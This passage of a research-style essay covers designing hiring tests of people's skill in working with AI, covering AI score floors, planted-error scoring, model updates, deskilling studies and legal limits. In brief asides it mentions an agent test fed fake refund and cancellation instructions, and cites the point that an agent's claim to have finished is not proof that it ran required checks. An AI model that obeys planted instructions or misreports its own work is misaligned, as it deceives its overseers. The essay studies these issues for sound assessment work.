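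(1 − c)² / ((1 + c)(1 − c)) = (1 − c) / (1 + c)

With a floor of 0.25, an item keeps 0.75/1.25 = 60% of its information. A test needs 1/0.60 = 1.67 times as many of these items to be as precise, so a 20-item test would need about 34.

| AI floor | Information kept | Items needed to match 20 items with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 23 |
| 0.10 | 82% | 25 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 34 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 60 |
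| 0.90 | 5% | 380 |

Extra items add little time to a multiple-choice test but a lot to a test made of real work. If each work task takes fifteen minutes, 20 tasks take five hours and 34 take eight and a half.

The test loses more information about weaker candidates. An item keeps a share 1 − c/P of its information, where c is the floor and P is the overall chance of success. With a floor of 0.25, an item keeps 73% of its information about someone with a 90% chance of doing the human part, but only 23% about someone with a 10% chance. Such a test would be poor at telling a beginner from someone who has learned a little.

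The AI also adds luck, because the same request can produce a good reply for one candidate and a bad one for another. This lowers the test's reliability, which is already reduced because people do well on some tasks and badly on others. Suppose the variance between people is 1, the variance from how well each person suits each task is 3, and the variance from the AI's randomness is 1. A ten-task test then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4/10) = 0.71, compared with 0.77 if the AI always gave the same reply. Reaching 0.80 would take 16 tasks instead of 12.

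### How to measure the floor in advance

Test makers can measure an AI floor, the score a candidate could get by using AI with little effort, before anyone takes the test. They try the low-effort strategies themselves on the exact model that candidates will use. They paste in the task, mark the reply as if a candidate had sent it, and repeat the process. By contrast, they usually learn how much guessing helps on a multiple-choice question only after many people have answered it.

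A few failures in a row are weak evidence that the floor, the chance that a run passes, is low. If the floor were 0.10, all of n runs would fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 runs and 4.7% for 29. At the usual 5% risk of error, it therefore takes 29 runs without a pass to show that the floor is below 0.10. Ten runs without a pass show only that it is below 0.26, and one pass in ten raises that limit to 0.39.

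Designers who try several strategies have to split the 5% risk among the strategies. With four, each would need 42 clean runs, or 168 runs per item. Peh and colleagues also require that a careful user be able to get full marks, because an item that nobody can pass also has a floor of zero.

Their own company screens each new item with just five runs of plain copying, which can show only that the floor is below 0.45. They acknowledge that this screen catches items the AI can do alone but doesn't show that the floor is low. If every floor were as high as 0.45, a 20-item test would be about as precise as an eight-item test with no floor.

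### What the AI could do alone

In late October 2026, Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulations of low-effort strategies on draft items for their test, using a current commercial model. They pasted the whole task into the model at once in 326 simulations and in pieces in 260. Without help, the model handled many of the features that make a task hard for people.

| What made the task hard | What the AI did | Runs |
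|---|---|---|
| Facts in a side panel or behind a button | Used them once they were pasted in | 5 of 5 on each of three tasks |
| A rule somewhere in the materials | Followed it | 10 of 10 |
| A calculation with several steps | Got it right | 5 of 5 |
| Two figures that contradict each other | Spotted the contradiction | 10 of 10 |
| A faulty draft, plus the source to check it against | Fixed every error | 15 of 15 |
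| People in the materials who disagree or apply pressure | Chose the cautious option | All runs of two tasks |

Many items in an oral arithmetic test are hard because they take several steps to calculate, but here the extra steps added no difficulty for the AI. Small hints in the materials also helped it. One task involved a decision that belonged to someone else, and the model mostly left it to that person. After the designers deleted two sentences that pointed to the issue, the model recommended a course of action itself in 7 or 8 of 10 runs.

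Skill at supervising an AI agent was especially hard to test. The test's designers left an agent to handle a night of scripted messages, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent issued no refunds and made no wrong cancellations, whether its instructions were careful, written by an AI or a single line long. Because bad instructions did no harm, the test couldn't show who writes good ones.

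The skills people need to work with AI agents on the job may be different ones. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), the review that found no validated test of the full set, includes noticing when new evidence has made an agent's plan obsolete and not accepting the agent's report that it has finished as proof that it ran the required checks. Testing these skills would mean recording what a candidate does while the agent works.

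Other items were hard for copiers because the model tended to make a particular mistake, such as leaving in a fault that a careful person would remove. These tendencies were unstable. On one item, the designers added six facts that closed gaps in the materials without changing the work for a person. When the model received the whole task at once, its rate of making the mistake dropped from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10, so a copier's chance of passing rose from about 10% to 60%. When it received the task in pieces, it still made the mistake every time.

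Ten of the 16 main items met the designers' standard against plain copying when judged on the work alone. Only three of those ten held up against every low-effort strategy the designers tried. Two of the three had passed without any test runs because the task design kept copying from succeeding, and the third was a task about checking a draft. Three more items held up against people who paste the task into an AI once, but not against people who pass along each new message. The other four needed extra questions about the candidate's own work.

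Even these results are probably optimistic. The designers had revised the items against the same model until the items passed, and tried most conditions only 5 or 10 times.

### Tasks that need the person

Test designers can release some of the information during the task. If a correct answer depends on a message that arrives after the candidate has pasted the task into an AI, the AI's first reply will be wrong however good the model is. Copying that reply also fails if the task requires an action the candidate never takes, such as stopping an automated process. These defences should still work when the model changes, but they don't stop a candidate who passes each new message to the AI. An item is safe from such a candidate only if the AI handles the new information badly or something else exposes the copying.

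Another remedy is to switch the AI off after the candidate submits the work, then ask short questions about it. Peh and colleagues count an answer as right if it correctly describes what the candidate submitted, even when the work itself is wrong. They deduct marks for mistakes in the work separately. This distinguishes someone who made a mistake from someone who doesn't know what they submitted.

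Some evidence suggests that people using AI can do better work without understanding it better. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The students did better on the tasks with Copilot but understood the code no better, and those whose performance improved most did not reliably gain more understanding. The students who understood the code best went back 4.7 times as often as the others to look at code they had just written. The study is small, and everyone worked without Copilot first, but its main result fits the earlier experiment with coding agents.

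Questions about a candidate's own work can also be cheap to ask. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) examined 247 students on an operating systems course who could use AI for their programming exercises. After each exercise, an AI system asked the student three questions about specific lines of the submitted code, within 16 minutes, and adjusted their difficulty based on the answers. The students typed their answers, and another AI model graded the transcript. The AI cost averaged at most $1.37 per sitting. On another course, human examiners spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral exams each.

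Automatic tests of the programs did not help tell these students apart, because nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale. Students' scores on the questions had almost no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07) but correlated 0.42 with their average grades. Nobody has yet compared the AI's grading with that of human examiners.

The correlation with grades suggests that the questions measure something real that the code no longer shows. But it may also mean that they mostly measure academic ability, which a conventional test can measure more cheaply. An employer wants a test of working with AI because that ability seems partly separate from solo ability. A test made up mostly of AI-off questions could end up measuring solo ability again. Peh and colleagues also warn that these questions may favour fluent readers and writers.

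### Scoring errors caught and errors made

Much of the skill in using AI is checking its output, so a test needs output that contains mistakes. Peh and colleagues first instructed the model to state something false, but it refused in all five runs and sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. They now use software to insert the errors after the model replies. The task must also prevent candidates from having the AI do the checking, because the model corrected every error when it had both the draft and the source.

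Counting only the errors a candidate catches would reward people who distrust everything. The designers therefore include true but surprising statements and also count how many of these the candidate wrongly changes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a real signal from noise, combines the two counts into one measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of errors corrected) − z(share of true statements changed)

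The function z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.75 becomes 0.674. For example, a careful candidate might be given a draft with ten statements, five of them wrong, then correct four of the errors and wrongly change one true statement. The usual method adds a half to each count and one to each total, because shares of 0 and 1 would give infinite values. The share of errors corrected is then 4.5/6 = 0.75, and the share of true statements changed is 1.5/6 = 0.25. The difference between their z values, d′, is 0.674 − (−0.674), or about 1.35.

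| Candidate | Errors corrected (of 5) | True statements changed (of 5) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes everything | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 5 | 3 | 1.17 |
| Careful | 4 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test counted only the errors caught, the careful candidate would score below the one who changed everything. With d′, the careful candidate comes first, and the two who used no judgement both get zero. The gap between 1.17 and 1.35 is too small to mean much on ten statements, so a test would need several such tasks. The SIAA Standard separately requires candidates to catch errors and to leave correct statements alone.

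How suspicious a candidate should be depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so test designers should tell candidates this. If missing an error is as bad as wrongly changing a true statement, the candidate should change anything that is more likely wrong than right. If missing an error is eight times as bad, as it might be in a tax return, the candidate should change anything with more than a one-in-nine chance of being wrong.

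### One item from start to score

The bookkeeping firm in the earlier examples could build an item like this one, with scoring adapted from Peh and colleagues' rules.

The candidate has 30 minutes, an AI assistant, twelve supplier invoices and the firm's payment rules, and has to send the manager a list of what to pay on Friday. Nine invoices are due, totalling $18,400. One of them, $6,200 for insurance, is much larger than the rest but genuine. After ten minutes, the candidate gets a message that a supplier has cancelled a $1,150 invoice and replaced it with one for $900, also due on Friday. The correct total is now $18,150. Once the candidate has sent the list, the AI switches off and one question appears: "Which invoices did you leave out, and why?"

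The firm first measures the floor, which is the chance that someone passes by only copying to and from the AI. Someone who pastes in the task at the start and sends the reply will have the wrong total. Someone who also pastes in the message will usually have the right total, perhaps in 90% of runs, but then has to explain a list they haven't read. If one in twenty of these people could guess a good enough answer, the floor would be 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the item would keep about 91% of its information. The firm can estimate the 90% from simulations, but it has to estimate the one in twenty by testing real people who are told to copy without reading.

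The marker then checks five objectives:

1. The amounts match the invoices.
2. The list follows the payment rules for the invoices supplied at the start.
3. The list includes the replacement invoice and leaves out the cancelled one.
4. The insurance bill is still on the list.
5. The candidate's answer to the question matches the list they sent.

The first two of the five objectives are the basic level. A candidate who meets both scores 40 plus 20 times the share of all five objectives met, except that meeting all five scores 100. The pass mark is 70. A careless slip that no competent person would make, such as leaving a placeholder unfilled, caps the score at 60, and a leak of private data caps it at 30.

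| What the candidate does | Objectives met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the task in once and sends the reply unread | 3 | 52 |
| Also pastes in the new message, but never reads the list | 4 | 56 |
| Works carefully, but removes the insurance bill as suspicious | 4 | 56 |
| Gets everything right | 5 | 100 |
| Gets everything right, but leaves "[manager's name]" in the message | 5 | 60 |
| Gets everything right, but pastes staff bank details into an unapproved tool | 5 | 30 |

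The marker ignores who drafted the list, because the manager needs a correct list whoever wrote it and nobody can reliably detect AI writing. Candidates get no marks for speed, because sending the AI's reply unread will always be fastest. If the marker is an AI, Peh and colleagues recommend using a model from a different family than the candidates' model, since language models tend to favour their own text.

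Peh and colleagues applied rules like these to 155 plain copies of the AI's answers on 12 items. Only one reached the passing standard, while 85 reached the basic level and 69 fell below it. Simulated careful users passed five of six items. Simulated candidates who didn't use the AI failed all six by rule, because their work gave no evidence of how well they could work with AI. When Peh and colleagues graded whole tests with one item for each skill, a single careless slip could fail a candidate. With two shorter items for each skill, the slip averaged out, but a leak of private information still meant failure.

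### When the model changes

A new AI model can raise the score that anyone could get by using it, even if the test stays the same. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes this happening to a hiring test at the AI company Anthropic. Applicants had four hours to make a program run faster on a simulated chip, and they could use AI. About 1,000 people took the test, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers.

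By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by leaving the whole task to Claude Code. A newer model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume, a lead on the team that uses the test, wrote a two-hour second version that began where Opus 4 started to struggle. It worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score.

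Hume then tried another realistic problem, which the same model solved. The version it could not solve consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language. Early scores on the puzzles fit well with the quality of candidates' past work, but the new test no longer resembles the job. Hume writes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have," though realism is much of the appeal of a work-sample test.

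Removing questions that current models can answer doesn't solve the problem for long. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions for testing AI systems, excluded any question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). When the exam first appeared in January 2025, every model scored below 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

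When an item's floor (the AI's chance of passing it alone) increases, candidates' pass rates go up even if their ability hasn't changed. If the floor rises from 0.10 to 0.60, someone with a 50% chance of doing the human part goes from passing 55% of the time to passing 80%. An employer who compared this year's applicants with last year's would mistake the AI's progress for better applicants.

Peh and colleagues therefore treat every change of model as a new version of the test. The designers have to remeasure every floor, retire items whose floors have risen too far, and put the old and new scores on one scale, much as the US military does when it changes its entrance test. Keeping the old model would avoid this work, but the test would then measure how well candidates work with a tool that employers no longer use.

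Simulations can measure the new floors, but they can't show how well people will work with the new model. Shao and colleagues compared three command-line agents and found that OpenAI's Codex did best alone, while Anthropic's Claude Code did best with people. In their study, the same people worked with several agents. A test maker could use a similar design to link scores from the old and new models, by having one group of people do some tasks with the old model and others with the new one.

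### What nobody has tested yet

Peh and colleagues used only simulated candidates, which are a poor substitute for people who use AI badly. An AI told to act like a candidate who shares too much data or changes too many correct statements still mostly acted carefully. The researchers propose a field study in which some people copy, some make light edits and others work carefully, to check whether the simulated floors match real ones.

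No one has shown that scores on such a test predict job performance, either. Peh and colleagues say they still need to compare scores with supervisors' judgements of real work. The nearest published evidence concerns GLAT, the multiple-choice test of knowledge about generative AI. Verí describes a study of 83 people in which GLAT scores predicted performance on tasks with AI better than people's ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT did. Researchers set those tasks, so the study did not measure performance in a job.

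The same review adds to the earlier doubts about self-ratings. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test scores, and found an average correlation of only 0.06. All three studies came from one research programme, so the figure may not hold elsewhere.

Hume reports that the highest scorer in the first group of applicants soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch, and that several of the team's best engineers came straight from university. These examples are encouraging, but Anthropic hired these people partly because of their scores, and it can't observe how the people it rejected would have done. The year-long study of new staff suggested earlier would avoid this problem, but the AI model may change before it ends. The second version of Hume's test lasted only several months, so it would have been out of use before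 such a study ended.

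## What are the reasons to keep testing people without AI?

An employer can test people without AI today, without waiting for a study showing that scores on a test with AI predict job performance. Some reasons for testing people without AI would remain even if that study existed, but they don't all justify the same test. For example, wanting to know what people can do alone doesn't always justify continuing to ask them to do sums aloud.

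### Noticing when the AI is wrong

Suppose pens sell at three for two dollars, and an AI assistant tells a bookkeeper that twelve cost $80 instead of $8. A bookkeeper who can't roughly do the sum in their head may miss the mistake and pay the bill.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people catch a chatbot's errors. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known puzzle of this kind asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

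People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. When people asked it a question and got a wrong answer, they accepted it about 80% of the time. The chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Everyone then took a conventional two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence. People who scored one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of solving a puzzle that the chatbot got wrong, which would raise a 31.5% chance to about 47%. The pattern held when Shaw and Nave pooled three experiments with 1,372 people. In the second experiment alone, though, fluid intelligence did not predict who followed the chatbot. The puzzles are also reasoning problems, which makes it less surprising that a reasoning test predicted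 who would solve them.

Incentives and feedback mattered as well as ability. In the third experiment, people who received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right, rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the others. An employer can therefore make staff more careful without hiring different people.

These figures also show how good a chatbot has to be before people are better off using it. If p is the share of puzzles it gets right, people break even when:

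p × 71.0 + (1 − p) × 31.5 = 45.8

The solution is p = 0.36. Current models get far more than 36% of such puzzles right, so on average people gain from using them even if they rarely check the answers. The argument for skill at checking is strongest in jobs where one missed error does more harm than many correct answers do good.

Knowing the subject helps people resist bad AI advice, but only a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI explained its reasoning in text, the two groups did not differ reliably. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams and found that a team's own skill did not predict how well it used AI. Strong teams tended to ignore good advice, weak teams tended to accept bad advice, and teams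 in the middle struck the best balance.

These reasons support testing whether applicants know the subject the AI will be working on. An employer could also use planted errors, as the SIAA Standard does. The same reasons support testing mental arithmetic only for jobs in which people catch mistakes by doing rough sums. Even in those jobs, human checking could become less valuable as AI systems get better at checking one another's work.

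### Effects with a tool and effects of a tool

In 1991 the education researchers Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson distinguished two effects that technology can have on thinking. The effect *with* a tool is how much better people do while they are using it. The effect *of* a tool is what using it does to their ability when they no longer have it:

effect with the tool = score with it − score without it

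effect of the tool = later unaided score of users − later unaided score of non-users

A bookkeeper might finish accounts faster with an AI assistant but, after a year, be slower without it than a colleague who never used one. Work records would show only the faster work. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that data from millions of AI conversations can show how people use AI but not whether they become more capable. Only experiments that take the AI away can show that, and the largest have had about a thousand participants.

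In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), Turkish high-school students practised mathematics and then took an exam without AI. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teachers' hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults worked on a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems.

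In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write code with a library they had never used, then quizzed them on it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. The students then took a test without help, and another a week later.

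| Study | While people had AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints only | Practice scores 127% higher | No detectable difference |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71% of problems solved, against 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | About two minutes faster, which could be chance | 50% on the quiz, against 67% |
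| Contractor and Reyes | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | 63.5% on the test, against 56.3%; a week later, 53.9% against 50.0% |

The results seem to depend on whether people still did the thinking. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of those with AI used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the later problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. In Contractor and Reyes' study, most students who used AI worked with it, often asking for explanations. The 9% who had it do the work wrote better essays at first but had lost that advantage a week later.

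Programmers followed the same pattern in Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). Those who left most of the coding or debugging to the AI averaged below 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the code averaged at least 65%. The AI group fell furthest behind on debugging, a skill programmers need to find faults in AI-written code.

People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have already been more motivated or more capable. The programmer groups also had only two to seven members each. Bastani and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which students got hints.

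All but one of the table's results come from tests given soon after people used AI, and the other test was given a week later. Fan cites a trial with 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The closest evidence on effects over years is research from the 1970s and 1980s, which found that adults with mentally demanding jobs kept their abilities better than those with undemanding ones. The psychologist Robert Sternberg cites this research in *Does AI increase cognitive abilities* and argues that people who hand their harder thinking to AI could lose ability in the same way.

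*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from a mathematics learning platform to look for a loss of learning across a whole population of students. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they must solve by moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Grade 5 pupils showed no detectable change. On supervised tests, college students' odds of getting word problems right fell by 25% relative to graph problems, though the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The researchers could not see which students used AI, but few other explanations would account for a change that affected only word problems and did not affect younger children.

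### Doctors who worked with AI

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can now mark possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but the researchers did not assign anyone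 at random, and a change in the patients or the season could also have lowered the rate.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

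| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed reliably from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

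The Norwegian and Polish results are compatible, since a loss of 15% or 20% in the odds of finding a polyp would fit both. The odds for experienced Norwegian doctors were 0.93 times as high afterwards (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), and the Polish figure was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). Starting out with the software may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who first learned with it did better colonoscopies later, but they studied only six doctors.

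If AI erodes skill, testing applicants once is not enough, because the loss would come after the employer hires them. A hospital that needs its doctors to work without AI when the software fails would have to keep testing them without it, on tasks such as colonoscopies rather than on arithmetic.

Unaided tests can also distinguish people who have a skill from those who rely on AI for it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of relying on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for teams in elite contests that ban AI. Two programmers can therefore hand in the same AI-assisted work and differ greatly in what they know. That difference matters to an employer only if the job sometimes requires using the skill without AI.

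### Comparing scores over decades

To tell whether a population's skills are rising or falling, researchers have to measure them the same way each time. In 1986 the designers of America's national survey of pupils changed the order and timing of its reading questions. The scores of nine- and seventeen-year-olds fell so sharply that few researchers believed them, and an investigation traced much of the drop to the changes. The survey has since kept a long-term assessment with largely unchanged content alongside a main one that follows the curriculum.

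The strongest reason to keep old items, including oral arithmetic, is that researchers need them to measure how abilities change across generations. Flynn could compare children's gains on Arithmetic with their gains on other subtests only because the Wechsler scale had kept all of those subtests for decades. If AI weakens unaided calculation over the next twenty years, researchers will need the old problems to detect it, but only some of them. A set of common questions in each edition is enough to link the scores, provided those questions still work the same way for each generation.

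Hiring rarely requires such comparisons, because an employer only has to choose among current applicants. A survey could keep the old test items, leaving employers free to use new ones.

The testing conditions have to stay the same too. Rismanchian and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, rose by 85% on unsupervised tests and fell by 25% on supervised ones. If performance on graph problems had not changed, a student who previously had a 60% chance of solving a word problem would now have about a 53% chance with supervision and a 74% chance without it. A school that saw only the unsupervised results would think its students had improved.

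Remote hiring tests have the same weakness, because an online test that only asks candidates not to use AI may measure some people alone and others with help. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites studies in which the same people took supervised and unsupervised tests. The pooled correlation between the two scores was 0.58, and in one highly publicised class it was 0.06. Employers who want to test people without AI now need to supervise the test.

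### What clinicians need to know

A test can help clinicians detect dementia even if no employer would pay for the ability it measures. A patient who keeps every appointment with the help of a phone may still have a treatable disease.

Help from AI could hide a decline in a person's own ability. If an overall IQ score has a typical error of 2.6 points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of 2.6 × √2 = 3.7 points. A fall therefore has to exceed about 1.96 × 3.7 = 7.2 points before a clinician can be fairly sure it is real. A 10-point fall in ability without AI exceeds that threshold. On an equally precise test with AI, the expected fall would be 10 times the correlation between ability with and without AI. At Riedl and Weidmann's higher estimate of that correlation, 0.64, the expected fall is 6.4 points, which the clinician could not tell from chance. This calculation is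 only a rough guide because the correlation comes from healthy people answering multiple-choice questions.

Tests with tools are useful in clinics too. A diagnosis of intellectual disability requires both low scores on mental tests and difficulty with everyday tasks such as handling money, and people now do many of those tasks with a phone. Someone planning a patient's care needs to know what the patient can manage with the devices they have at home.

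Diagnosis requires unaided tasks and up-to-date norms, but it doesn't require any particular old task. Pearson's decision to make Arithmetic optional is consistent with this, although clinicians who follow one patient over time still have a reason to keep the old subtests.

### Gaps between groups

Ability tests exclude a larger share of Black than white applicants in the United States. Sackett and colleagues' 2022 review found an average score gap of 0.79 standard deviations for ability tests, 0.67 for work-sample tests and 0.23 for structured interviews, where all applicants answer the same planned questions. If scores are normally distributed and half of the white applicants pass, the share of Black applicants who pass is 1 − Φ(d), where d is the gap and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point.

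| Method | Gap in standard deviations | Black applicants who pass | Ratio to the white pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability test | 0.79 | 21% | 0.43 |
| Work-sample test | 0.67 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Test of working with AI (predicted) | 0.27 to 0.51 | 31% to 39% | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 41% | 0.82 |

The predicted gap on a test of working with AI is the ability-test gap multiplied by the correlation between solo ability and ability to work with AI, using 0.34 and 0.64. This assumes that the groups differ in working with AI only as much as their solo scores imply. Real scores could easily turn out differently. The work-sample result is a reason for caution, because it shows that a test resembling the job can have nearly as large a gap as an abstract one. The modern ability test for public safety jobs and the experiment on AI and education gaps are more encouraging. But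 AI also makes everyone's work more alike, and if it shrinks the gap and the spread of scores by the same proportion, just as many people from each group will pass as before.

Unequal access to AI could add to the differences between candidates' scores. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people gained eight percentage points more from GPT-4o than from the weaker Llama model. If candidates bring their own assistants to a test, those who pay for a better model could gain a similar advantage. An employer can give everyone the same model, but some candidates will have had more practice with it. An unaided test avoids this problem, although practice and coaching affect conventional tests too.

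AI removes a barrier for some applicants. A dyslexic candidate, for example, may write a clear report with an AI assistant but a poor one without it. If the job allows the assistant, the unaided test measures something the employer doesn't need.

### What the law requires

American law on hiring tests goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests, one of them the Wonderlic, for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that either requirement was related to performing the jobs. The workers didn't have to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

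Congress wrote this principle into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. If a test excludes one group disproportionately, the employer must show that it is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. Even then, applicants can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful method with a smaller gap. Federal guidelines treat a pass rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign, and only the structured interview in the table meets that threshold. The 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust scores by race, so they can't close a gap by using separate norms for each racial group. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the statute remained in place and applicants could still sue.

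Under the federal guidelines, an employer can defend a work sample by showing that it reproduces an important part of the job. To defend a test of a general mental trait, such as reasoning, the employer needs evidence that scores predict job performance. A bookkeeping firm that still tests applicants' mental arithmetic therefore needs studies of jobs like its own, and studies that predate accounting software would be easy to challenge.

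A test with AI would be easier to defend if candidates used the same tools on the same kind of work as employees do. A general test of "AI skill" would need predictive evidence, which nobody has published. It would also need new evidence whenever the model changes, because an employer would struggle to defend the test with results from an older model. An employer's legal defence therefore depends on evidence about the current job, whether the test items are old or new.

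British employers face a similar legal standard under the Equality Act 2010, which requires any practice that disadvantages one group to be a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

### The dispute over graduate hiring

*A Critical Review of the Use of Cognitive Ability Testing* (Woods and Patterson, 2024) argues that ability tests make access to graduate jobs and professions such as law and medicine more unequal. Recruiters with thousands of applicants often give the test first, which gives it far more influence than its validity justifies, especially now that estimates of that validity have fallen. Woods and Patterson want employers to reduce the weight of the tests immediately and eventually replace them.

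Kulikowski and colleagues disagreed in the same journal in 2025, defending the tests for both hiring and admissions. Kulikowski had already argued that it was premature to rethink the role of ability tests because the lower figures depend on too many subjective decisions about method.

The arithmetic supports Woods and Patterson's complaint about early screening. If the average scores of white and Black applicants differ by 0.79 standard deviations, a screen that passes the top 20% of white applicants passes only about 5% of Black applicants. The Black pass rate is then 0.26 times the white pass rate, compared with 0.43 times when half of the white applicants pass. The same test therefore disadvantages Black applicants more when an employer sets a higher passing score.

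Reducing the weight helps less than it may seem. If an employer combines an ability test with a structured interview, and the two scores are unrelated, the gap in the combined score is:

gap = (w₁ × 0.79 + w₂ × 0.23) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

With equal weights on the test and the interview, the gap is 0.72, barely smaller than for the test alone. With a quarter of the weight on the test and the rest on the interview, it is 0.47. An employer who wants a much smaller gap has to cut the test's weight drastically, which brings the short-term proposal close to the long-term one.

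Whether to keep the test depends largely on what would replace it. Structured interviews had the highest validity in Sackett and colleagues' review, at 0.42, but interviewing thousands of applicants is expensive, which is why recruiters screen with tests. Application essays and unsupervised online tasks are cheaper, but AI can now do them for the candidate. Many recruiters would probably use degrees and grades instead, and Woods and Patterson themselves point out that relying on academic results disadvantages applicants from poorer families.
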